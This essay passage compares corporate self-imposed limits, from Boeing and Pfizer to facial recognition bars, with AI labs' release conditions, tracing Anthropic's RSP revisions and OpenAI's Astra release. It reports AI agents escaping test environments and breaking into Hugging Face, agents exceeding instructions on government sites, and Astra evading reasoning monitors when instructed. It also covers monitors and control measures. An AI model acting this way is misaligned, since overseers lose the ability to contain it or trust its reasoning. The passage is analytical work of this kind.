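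Uber had cut back its practice of putting two people in each test car, and restored it after Herzberg's death. Transport Topics reported that the NTSB also blamed the driver's inattention and noted that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk, probably while impaired by drugs. The driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Prosecutors found no basis for charging Uber.

### Facial recognition for the police

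Amazon, Microsoft and IBM announced their promises on facial recognition within days of one another in June 2020, while Americans were protesting against the police killing of George Floyd. Civil rights groups had long warned that the technology could lead to wrongful arrests. In a 2018 test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon's Rekognition software wrongly matched 28 members of Congress to police mugshots, though Amazon disputed how the group had run the test.

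The three promises differed in scope, though they sounded alike. IBM's chief executive told Congress that the company would stop selling general-purpose facial recognition to anyone. Amazon stopped police from using Rekognition for one year, which it hoped "might give Congress enough time to implement appropriate rules", according to Fortune (2020). It kept supplying organisations that look for missing children and trafficking victims (Biometric Update, *Amazon pauses sale of facial biometrics to police*). Microsoft said it did not sell facial recognition to American police departments and would not until there was a national law.

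Amazon's bar took effect immediately, and a sheriff's office in Oregon, one of its few known police customers, stopped using the software. Near the end of the year, when Congress had still not acted, Amazon extended the bar "until further notice" instead of letting it expire (Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021)). In June 2024 its executives said they had kept their word. A former employee suing Amazon in Britain claimed that it had sold the technology to British police (Biometric Update's *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*), which would mean that it had evaded the bar.

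The bar in Amazon's terms of service is also narrower than the headlines suggested. It applies only to police departments' use of the software's face-comparison feature in criminal investigations.

Microsoft gave up no existing police customers when it banned American police from using its face-recognition service, so the ban was largely untested at first. It later wrote the ban into the service's terms, where customers and journalists could check it.

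IBM's bar was the widest and did not last as well. In 2023 *The Verge* and Liberty Investigates reported that IBM had signed a contract worth about $70 million to build the British government a biometrics system that would let police match faces. IBM replied that this was not general-purpose facial recognition and that police would not use it for mass surveillance. Its 2020 letter did say "general purpose", so this defence may be literally correct. But few people who read the letter at the time would have expected such a contract, so it seems fair to describe the bar as narrowed.

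Despite this, American police kept using facial recognition because other companies went on selling it. One of them, Clearview AI, sells software that searches billions of photographs collected from the internet. Its chief executive told the BBC in 2023 that American police had used the software nearly a million times.

### Drugs for executions

Drug companies have gone much further to control what happens to their products after sale. Most American executions use lethal injection, typically an anaesthetic followed by drugs that stop the prisoner's breathing and heart. These drugs also have medical uses, so a manufacturer cannot stop making them without harming patients.

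Pfizer (2016) announced in May 2016 that it would restrict seven products used in executions, selling them only to selected wholesalers, distributors and direct buyers such as hospitals that agreed not to resell them to prisons for executions. Government buyers had to certify that they would not use the drugs for punishment, according to JURIST's *UN rights chief welcomes Pfizer measures to prevent use of drugs* (2016), and Pfizer promised to monitor where its products went. More than 20 other American and European companies had already taken similar steps, leaving Pfizer as the last open-market source (GBH's *Pfizer to stop selling drugs for use in lethal injections* (2016)).

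State governments found several ways round these controls to carry out death sentences. In 2017 Arkansas used a paralysing drug made by Pfizer. The wholesaler, McKesson, sued to get the drug back, alleging that the state had bought it under false pretences, but the state's supreme court let the executions go ahead, and Arkansas executed four men in eight days. That November Nebraska announced plans to execute a prisoner with four drugs, at least three of which Pfizer made, and would not reveal where it got them. Pfizer demanded the return of any of its products, according to Outsourcing-Pharma's *Pfizer demands return of drugs set for use in US lethal injections* (2017). In 2018 Nebraska used the same combination to execute a different prisoner, after another manufacturer, Fresenius Kabi, failed to stop it in court.

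Many states also passed laws to hide who supplied their execution drugs, and some bought from compounding pharmacies, which mix drugs to order. In 2016, a campaigner quoted in the Catholic magazine America predicted that states would turn to pharmacies willing to ignore their profession's ethical standards. The federal government used a drug from a supplier it would not name when it executed 13 people between July 2020 and January 2021. Alabama has since used nitrogen gas, which removes the need to buy from a drug company.

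As far as anyone knows, Pfizer has kept its bar on the use of its drugs in lethal injections, but it failed to prevent that use. WHYY's *Pfizer says it's blocking use of drugs for lethal injections* predicted a "limited immediate impact" because states were already finding other sources. The United States carried out 20 executions in 2016 and more than 40 in 2025.

The manufacturers' bars had some effect. South Carolina executed nobody between 2011 and September 2024, largely because it could not get the drugs, and resumed after passing a law to keep its supplier secret. The bars may also have done some harm. When states could not get their preferred anaesthetic, several switched to midazolam, a sedative that many doctors say may leave a prisoner able to feel pain. A company that wants to keep its own products out of executions can reasonably call its bar a success, but one that wants fewer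 or less painful executions has to consider what states will do instead.

### Why some limits lasted longer

| Limit | Who could lift it | Pressure | How long it lasted | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing: MCAS must not interfere with pilots | Programme managers | Airbus's orders; the aim of avoiding simulator training | Already broken when the plane entered service | Evaded |
| Lehman: caps on risk | Senior executives | Rivals' profits | Lehman first raised the overall cap within a year of changing its strategy | Narrowed and evaded |
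| Uber: two people in each test car | Self-driving division | The race to launch a taxi service | Until about October 2017; restored after the crash | Narrowed |
| Amazon: no police use of face matching | Amazon's executives | Police demand; no action by Congress | From June 2020; Amazon claimed in 2024 to be keeping it | Kept, though a former employee disputes this |
| Microsoft: no sales to American police | Microsoft's executives | Police demand | From June 2020; later part of its terms of service | Largely untested |
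| IBM: no general-purpose facial recognition | IBM's executives | A British government contract | About three years | Narrowed |
| Pfizer: no sales for executions | Pfizer's executives | State prisons | From May 2016 | Kept, but executions continued |

At Boeing and Lehman, engineers and risk managers could warn about a problem, but the people who decided also had a schedule or a profit target to meet. Outsiders could not see that the company had broken its limit until after the damage. Amazon and Pfizer had announced their limits to customers, so a wholesaler, a journalist or an unhappy employee could catch them breaking their word. The vaccine makers' pledge had the same advantage. But a public promise can be too vague to check, as Responsible Care's was, and IBM's wording did not stop it from signing the British contract.

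None of these companies openly repealed its limit. This fits the prediction that organisations with a reputation to protect will narrow a bar rather than repeal it. However, Boeing, Lehman and Uber had told the public little about their limits, so less of their reputation depended on keeping them.

An obvious objection is that these cases were chosen in hindsight because they ended in disaster. If property prices had recovered in 2008, nobody would have written a multi-volume report on Lehman, and Fuld might have looked bold for ignoring his risk managers. Inquiries also make warnings look clearer than they did at the time, because investigators know which of the many worries in a company's emails turned out to matter.

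This objection applies less to evidence that dates from before the disasters. Boeing's representatives reported undue pressure two years before the first crash, and Lehman doubled its limit on leveraged loans in practice while its profits were still high. But without a similar survey from Airbus, we can't tell whether Boeing's 39% is unusual for the industry or normal for people who check their own employer's work.

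A more serious problem is that the limits that lasted cost the companies little money. Amazon had few police customers, and executions use a tiny fraction of the drugs that Pfizer sells to hospitals. But Boeing had more than 3,600 orders for the 737 MAX by the time the FAA certified it, and Lehman's limits conflicted with its whole growth strategy. Amazon might have behaved more like Boeing if the police had been its largest customer. An AI lab's release condition is public, like Amazon's promise, but it applies to the product that brings in most of the lab's money, so the temptation to abandon it is probably closer to what Boeing faced.

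## How AI labs have rewritten their release conditions

Anthropic issued nine versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) between September 2023 and July 2026. OpenAI replaced its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was rewriting it again by August 2026. Outsiders learned of Boeing's and Lehman's internal limits mainly from investigations, but anyone can compare the labs' old and new texts. Most of the revisions loosened some provisions and tightened others. The exception is Anthropic's February 2026 version, which withdrew the promise that had made its policy well known.

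### Anthropic's promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic sorted its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. A footnote allowed Anthropic to loosen its rules, after consulting governments, in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

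The second version, in October 2024, greatly widened the escape clause, extending it from emergencies to competition. If any other developer passed a danger threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could lower its own requirements, on the reasoning that it would add little to the risk. It would have to acknowledge the overall danger publicly and press the US government to regulate. The main text still committed the company "not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards, in the wording of version 2.2.

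The same revision relaxed the testing rules. Anthropic had reviewed its first year under the policy and found several places where it had not followed the letter of it, which Anthropic (2026) still lists on its page of policy updates:

- It finished one round of tests three days after the three-month deadline. The new policy allowed six months.
- In one area, its tests were not designed to give the required safety margin, which was meant to provide a warning well before a model became dangerous. The new policy replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement to estimate how further progress would affect the results.
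- It changed a test of how well models work on their own without first changing the policy, which arguably required it to. The new policy no longer fixed the tests in advance.

In each case Anthropic missed a requirement and then made it easier to meet. None of these lapses seems to have been dangerous, and the company disclosed them itself. Its explanation that rushing tests makes them worse is believable. But within about a year, the three-month interval from 2023 had turned out not to be a firm rule.

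Anthropic made two smaller revisions in the spring of 2025, as it prepared to use its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. In March it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below. On 14 May it narrowed the range of potential thieves that its ASL-3 security had to stop. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state, but it now excluded all sophisticated insiders and any insider whom a state had compromised. Eight days later the company released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3.

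Anthropic argued that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, not from an employee stealing the model. That may be right, but the timing gives reason for suspicion, because the company relaxed the standard just before it had to meet it. Anthropic has not published an assessment of its security against the old standard, so it is unclear from the texts whether it would have failed.

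### What version 3 withdrew

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic divided its policy into two parts. One contains plans that Anthropic expects to carry out whatever other companies do. The other contains stricter recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

When a model reaches the threshold for dramatically speeding up research, the industry recommendation is that its developer make a strong argument that even teams backed by leading states could not use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security projects, keep central records of its AI development, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. It could do all of this and still be unable to make that argument. Under earlier versions of its policy, it would then have had to stop.

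Anthropic replaced the pause with two kinds of document. The company sets public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, calls them "not hard commitments", and grades its own progress towards them. It must also explain, in a Risk Report due every three to six months, why the benefits of its models justify the dangers. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each report.

One of the new rules applies when the argument that rivals will go ahead anyway plays a major role in Anthropic's decision to proceed. The company must then write a report that compares its safeguards with its competitors' and describes what it has done to encourage regulation. Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the directors, must both approve the report. This makes the argument harder to use, though Anthropic's own executives judge whether it played a major role.

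An appendix contains what remains of the promise to delay. Two of its three commitments can delay a model, but only if it is "highly capable", which at first meant able to compress two years of AI progress into one.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Delay as needed until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
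| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | Delay as needed until its own safeguards are at least as good |
| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

The first situation may be rare, since Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart. In the second situation, one careless competitor is enough to release Anthropic. If Anthropic had four such rivals, each with an independent 80% chance of providing strong evidence, there would be only a 41% chance that all four would provide it.

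The new arrangement also reverses the default when Anthropic is unsure what its rivals are doing. Before February 2026, the bar applied unless Anthropic had grounds to invoke the exception. Now Anthropic has no duty to delay unless it has strong evidence about its competitors, and it concedes that it will often lack enough information to tell what they are doing.

### The changes since February 2026

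Anthropic amended the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that the company could still pause whenever it thought a pause appropriate. Under the current text, it "would strongly consider" pausing to make its models safer. This commits Anthropic to very little, but it prevents anyone from later claiming that the policy allows a pause only in the situations in the table. Version 3.2 gave the Trust the power to demand an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers.

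Version 3.3 made the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons broader in one respect and narrower in another. Previously, the weapon had to threaten damage far beyond that of Covid-19. Comparable damage is now enough, so the policy covers more weapons. But the model must now substitute for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists, whereas before it only had to significantly help a team of experts. A model that gave experts a great deal of help without replacing such a specialist might have met the old threshold but not the new one.

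Version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July, changed the threshold for automated AI research. Anthropic treats the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress has doubled, or Anthropic expects it to double, probably because of automation. Doubling means making two years of ordinary progress in one. In Anthropic's example, ordinary progress multiplies a model's effective computing power by 9 in a year, so doubled progress would multiply it by 81 (9 × 9).

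The July amendment settled a case that the earlier wording had left open. Suppose progress without AI tools would have slowed to half its old pace, and the tools restore the old pace. AI has then doubled the speed of research relative to what it would have been, but progress is no faster than before. Anthropic decided that this does not meet the threshold, because the trend might simply continue instead of accelerating. The decision is defensible if the aim is to detect runaway progress, but it also means that a lab could come to depend on AI for half of its progress without meeting the threshold.

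Anthropic soon said that it had met the threshold even under the narrower definition. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company told investors this on 10 November, based on what it expected from future models. The day before, Anthropic had stated that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold on its own. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, but that the public cannot check the claim to investors because Anthropic has not released the forecasts behind it.

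Under version 2.2, Anthropic would have had to stop unless it could show that it had the required safeguards. Under version 3.4, it has to delay only if one of the first two situations in the table applies. The same month, Anthropic announced a voluntary delay to its next model. It also voluntarily waits 14 days before using certain new models to improve their successors, a practice that *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) describes as experimental. Amodei hopes to "formalize" such steps over time.

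### The argument over version 3

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. The first was that its tests had become ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the results did not prove that the risk was high. The company also supported a long laboratory trial, and its results were unclear too. By the time such studies end, more powerful models are available.

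This explains why Anthropic had trouble persuading other companies and governments. It is a weaker reason for dropping the pause, because Anthropic had already applied the stricter safeguards when it could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, and said the cost was reasonable.

The second reason was that governments had done little. Anthropic had hoped that regulation would bind everyone by the time models became very dangerous, but American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The third was that no company could build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report, which found that protecting a model against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

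These two reasons are more persuasive together. If the safeguards are impossible and rivals are free to continue, a company that promises to wait for them is promising to stop competing, perhaps for good. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark that PC Gamer repeated. But the original promise was meant for the case in which a company can build a dangerous model and cannot make it safe. Anthropic had learned that this case was likely, and that it did not want to be the only company to stop.

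Anthropic withdrew its promise before it was tested. Its new policy acknowledged that no careful developer had yet paused while others raced ahead. The Pentagon similarly dropped its limit on cluster munitions a year before the limit took full effect, and five countries left the landmine treaty in peacetime.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, defended the change in a personal capacity. He argued that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He thought people had too readily assumed that Anthropic was making commitments it could not undo. The October 2024 footnote supports him, but the commitment not to train or deploy was on the first page, while the exception was in a footnote. In his own 2024 essay on such commitments, he described delaying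 a model "if needed" without saying that the delay would depend on what rivals did, though he did discuss the danger that only responsible companies would comply.

Anthropic's policy did affect what the company built. Anthropic credits it with forcing the development of classifiers, programs that block dangerous questions and answers about weapons, which it put into use in May 2025. But critics argue that Anthropic never made a commitment at all, because it could rewrite the promise whenever it liked. Schelling would have had some sympathy with this view. The promise worked while the safeguards were manageable, but the critics are right that it did not bind Anthropic when they were too burdensome, which was the case that mattered most to outsiders.

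An open repeal is arguably better than a silent breach, because governments and customers at least know that they cannot count on the promise. Anthropic could have written undemanding definitions of the higher safety levels and claimed to comply with them, but it says it rejected this because it would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Lehman did something similar when it left its largest risks out of the calculation. But praising companies for candour also makes it easier for them to withdraw their next promise.

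The public goals that replaced the pause have some effect too. In February Anthropic set a goal of finding more ways around its own biological and chemical weapons safeguards than all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It had only "moderate confidence" that it would succeed by January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed in October 2026. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and no model's release depended on it.

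Amodei has since made a new promise of sorts, writing in November that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This covers the same situation as the old policy, but it has no threshold or test, and the company is the only judge.

### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI's 2025 framework changed its release conditions less than Fortune's (2025) comparison suggests. Fortune reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing "high risk" models with appropriate safeguards, having previously ruled out anything above "medium risk". But a dangerous model with good safeguards could be released under either version. In 2023 OpenAI graded a model after applying its safeguards, so such a model could still count as medium. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI grades the model's abilities first and then judges separately whether the safeguards are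 sufficient.

The revision did loosen the framework in other ways. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion, which in 2023 had included the danger of a model that could talk almost anyone into acting against their own interests. It explained that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) and that it would rely on its usage rules instead. Zvi was unconvinced, arguing in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* that society's need to respond to persuasive AI did not excuse OpenAI from doing its part. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework instead for leaving it very unclear how much assurance OpenAI would need before judging its safeguards against misuse good enough.

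The most important addition was an escape clause that lets OpenAI loosen its release conditions if a rival makes a dangerous release. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires the company to first confirm rigorously that the risk has changed. OpenAI must also announce the change to its conditions, judge that it will not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival.

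The requirement that OpenAI stay more protective than its rival matters most. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 99 of every 100 attempts at misuse, and a rival released an equally capable model whose safeguards stopped 60, anyone planning an attack would probably use the rival's model. OpenAI could then argue that lowering its own figure to 61 would add little risk. The rival could not use a similar clause to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be better. The clause therefore prevents a downward spiral between two companies that both obey it, but the least careful developer's safeguards still determine how far everyone else can lower theirs.

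OpenAI decides whether it has met all four conditions, and it may not be able to learn much about a rival's safeguards. It does not appear to have used the clause. Using it without an announcement would break OpenAI's own framework, so employees and journalists have a specific violation to look for.

The framework also didn't specify safeguards for models at its highest level, "Critical". OpenAI was to "halt further development" of such a model until it had specified adequate ones, and it expected to update the framework before it had a model at that level. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that Astra might qualify, and Constantin reported the same day that the rewrite was under way. When OpenAI confirmed the finding two weeks later, it still cited the framework of April 2025. OpenAI was therefore deciding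 what safeguards to require when it already had a model that would need them, which gave it an obvious reason to choose requirements it could meet.

### How other labs treat rivals

Google DeepMind and Meta have also tied their frameworks to what rivals do, though less visibly. In its September 2025 framework, Google DeepMind presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. It warns that its adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations do something similar, but sets no conditions like OpenAI's.

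Meta's framework of February 2025 includes an exception for rivals' releases in the test for whether the bar applies, rather than in a separate clause. Meta asks whether a model would "uniquely" enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack. If a rival has already released a model that could do the same, the answer may be no, in which case the bar does not apply. Meta would not have to lower any requirement or announce anything.

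| Policy | What a rival has to do | What the lab may then do | Must it tell the public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Threaten an imminent catastrophe | Loosen its rules after consulting governments | Yes |
| Anthropic, October 2024 to February 2026 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Yes |
| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Be close behind, or lack strong safeguards | Proceed, since the duty to delay does not apply | Yes, if the argument about rivals affects its decision |
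| OpenAI, since April 2025 | Release a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Lower its safeguards, but not to the rival's level | Yes |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Not adopt similar safeguards | Not adopt them either | No stated duty |
| Meta, February 2025 | Release a model that enables the same attack | Treat its own model as below the threshold | No stated duty |

OpenAI's clause is the easiest of these to check, and the theory of escape clauses suggests it should do the least damage, because using it would embarrass the company somewhat. Google DeepMind's and Meta's wording would let them relax their release conditions without anyone noticing.

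### Narrowed or repealed

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Trust. OpenAI's leadership controls its framework, with oversight from a board committee. No outsider had to consent to any of these revisions.

| Revision | Main change to the release condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | Wider exception for rivals; less frequent and less specific tests | Narrowed |
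| Anthropic 2.1, March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests early; added new thresholds | Narrowed in part |
| Anthropic 2.2, May 2025 | Excluded more insiders from the security standard | Narrowed |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | Added the clause on rivals; stopped tracking persuasion | Narrowed; repealed for persuasion |
| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | Withdrew the promise to pause regardless of rivals | Repealed after 29 months |
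| Anthropic 3.1 and 3.2, April 2026 | Confirmed the freedom to pause; gave the Trust more power | Not loosened |
| Anthropic 3.3, May 2026 | Covered more weapons, but required more capable models | Mixed |
| Anthropic 3.4, July 2026 | Excluded AI-driven progress that only offsets a slowdown | Narrowed |

This fits the prediction that companies with a reputation at stake tend to narrow a deployment bar, and repeal it openly when they can point to rivals. Some of the entries are debatable because an honest correction and a convenient one can look the same in writing. Telling them apart would require knowing which models the company was testing at the time and who asked for the change.

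Anthropic also now has a separate document from the RSP that covers its legal obligations. OpenAI (2026) published a similar document in May and described the Preparedness Framework as still the foundation of its approach. Readers have to follow two documents for each company, and the stricter promises may be in the one that the law does not enforce.

### Three attempts to score the labs

Wang and other academic researchers scored companies on eight White House pledges, using detailed criteria for each. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was just over half. The researchers favour greater transparency, and because they relied on public evidence, companies that disclosed more tended to score higher.

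*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* rates the quality of twelve written safety frameworks on 65 criteria. It comes from SaferAI, a non-profit that wants AI companies to manage risk as the nuclear and aviation industries do. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have reached only 52%. Almost none of the companies had stated how much risk they would accept or which capabilities would make them pause development. The scores are low partly because SaferAI set a demanding standard, but the missing pause thresholds are a serious gap by any standard, because without them nobody can tell when a company that promised to pause should do so.

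The Future of Life Institute, which has campaigned for a pause in advanced AI development since 2023, asks a panel of independent experts to grade companies on their conduct as well as their policies. In its December 2025 index, Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and the other five companies some form of D. No company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI more capable than people. The institute chooses the experts and the questions, so the ranking is probably more informative than the grades.

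All three assessments predate version 3 of the RSP. They also rank different labs first because they measure different things, with OpenAI leading on disclosure and Anthropic on the quality of its policies. None of them measured whether a company had held back a model it wanted to release. A lab could score well on all three without ever having done so, and a lab with a poor framework could delay a model because its engineers were worried. Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause, it put off training its next model, although the text of its policy did not require the delay.

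## What AI labs did when a model reached their own limits

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework was five months old when the company released GPT-4o in May 2024. OpenAI had promised to test its most capable models for dangerous abilities before releasing them. That July the *Washington Post* reported that the safety team had squeezed the tests into one week to meet a launch date, and that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted the launch had been stressful for its staff. It rated the model a medium risk, which was low enough to release.

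If the employees' account is right, OpenAI weakened its bar in practice. It ran the tests but left less time to look for problems, much as the biologists in Hill and Stein's study did when they feared a rival. No later evidence suggests that GPT-4o crossed any of the framework's thresholds. The rush therefore probably did little harm of the kind the framework covers, though nobody could have known that when OpenAI set the release date.

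In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving testers days to examine its latest models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI said it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation. Automation saves time on a fixed list of questions but helps less in finding dangers that nobody thought to list. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

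Labs also published their results late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and its first safety report on the model three weeks later, explaining that the March version was experimental. OpenAI published no separate report for GPT-4.1 because it said the model was not a frontier model. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 that July and its safety report in August, though an adviser said the company had tested the model for dangerous abilities. When a report is late, nobody outside the lab can check whether it met its release condition until customers are already using the model, though the delay does not prove that the lab skipped its tests.

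### Anthropic's two restricted releases

Anthropic first applied its ASL-3 safeguards on 22 May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It had promised to use them for any model that could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. In one trial, people who used Opus 4 to plan how to acquire a biological weapon scored about two and a half times as high as people who had only the internet. Anthropic applied the safeguards as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model released the same day, stayed under the older rules.

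Anthropic kept its bar for Opus 4, which it would probably have released with weaker safeguards if it had promised nothing. But there is no public evidence that the bar delayed the release. Anthropic had been preparing the safeguards for months, and it never had to choose publicly between them and a launch date.

Anthropic gave up more in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. The model could find and exploit serious flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to repair them. Through Project Glasswing, it gave access to about a dozen partners, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to about 40 other organisations that maintain important software, and offered them up to $100 million in free use. Anthropic wrote that its Responsible Scaling Policy had not required the restriction, so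 its executives could have lifted it at any time without breaking a rule.

Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos in June, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*. Dianne Penn, one of Anthropic's heads of product, called that release "deliberately more conservative". The public had waited about two months for a more limited model. The restriction may also have suited Anthropic commercially, because the model was expensive to run and the announcement made the company's technology sound formidable. That does not mean Anthropic invented the danger, and OpenAI was restricting a model for similar reasons within months.

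OpenAI had already limited the first release of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but it did so under a government access process. OpenAI accepted the process as the best route to wider release within weeks, while objecting that such a process kept the best tools from people who needed them. This objection suggests that OpenAI wanted to release the model more widely and that the process was delaying it.

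### OpenAI slows down Astra

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model when they escaped the test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A bar on releasing models could not have prevented this, because it happened during internal testing. OpenAI's framework also requires safeguards during development, but only for models rated Critical, and the company had rated GPT-5.6 Sol one level lower, at High. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

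OpenAI then stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, and reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. For two weeks, it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and learns from its scores. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the pause covered only some aspects of training.

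On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" abilities at the framework's Critical level in Astra, which had not been involved in the break-in. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after a few days of tests. OpenAI paused any internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security rules. A White House official told Axios that the company had volunteered its plans to delay the release.

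The two-week halt was over by 18 August, but OpenAI was still holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. OpenAI wrote that the new security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Its new monitoring system alone used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI restarted the run on 28 August. If the hold began in July with the wider pause, it lasted at least four weeks.

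It is debatable whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. Its framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the company had specified adequate safeguards, but some work on Astra continued throughout August. OpenAI could reply that it had not yet confirmed that Astra was Critical, and that the continuing work met the stricter rules. That reading is reasonable, but it means OpenAI only partly slowed its work after finding that it could not rule out that Astra was Critical. A strict reader of the framework might have expected a full stop.

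### The case for releasing it

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical and, in the same announcement, judged that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. Its leaders made that decision, with a board committee overseeing them. OpenAI gave several grounds:

- Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of tests that tried to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.
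- In tests modelled on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get at the surrounding security systems 56% of the time when its usual safeguards were off. Astra never did.
- Automated monitors would read the model's reasoning and actions and stop anything that looked unauthorised.
- Only a small group of testers would at first be able to use its most advanced cybersecurity abilities.

These are large improvements, but the framework never defined how much improvement was enough. A 91.5% refusal rate may also offer less protection than it suggests. If each attempt to trick the model had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk is probably much lower, because real attempts are not independent and an attacker would also have to get past the monitors and the limits on access. The case for release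 therefore relied heavily on those monitors and limits.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, also disclosed a weakness in the monitors. Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. When researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI argued that Astra was less likely to break safety rules, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation using more than 54,000 internal tasks. However, if the flags depend on what a model writes in its reasoning, some of that drop could be due to undetected misbehaviour.

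OpenAI deserves credit for publishing this. But the case also shows the problem with letting a company judge its own safeguards, because a stricter judge could have read the same evidence and asked OpenAI to wait another month.

OpenAI kept to its bar, but only briefly, and began releasing the model 27 days after first warning that the model might be Critical. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI has not published the release date it had planned before the warning, so it is unclear how long the warning delayed the release.

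Outsiders disagreed about how much credit OpenAI deserved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk*, noted that OpenAI's agents had escaped their test environments at least three times in the previous three weeks. In Muncaster (2026), *OpenAI Pauses Some Development of Astra Model on Security Concerns*, the head of a security company argued that limiting legitimate customers only made matters worse, since criminals could already use freely available models with similar abilities. This version of the argument that someone else will do it anyway depends on those models being as capable as Astra, and OpenAI's results suggest that Astra was well ahead even of the company's own previous model. John Strand, who owns another security firm, welcomed the slowdown but thought the companies had shown that nobody could trust them to police themselves.

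### A second pause and a cancelled release

OpenAI again paused training its latest models on 25 September, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching US government websites. It said it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Some lawmakers wanted the labs to slow down, but President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" while it led China.

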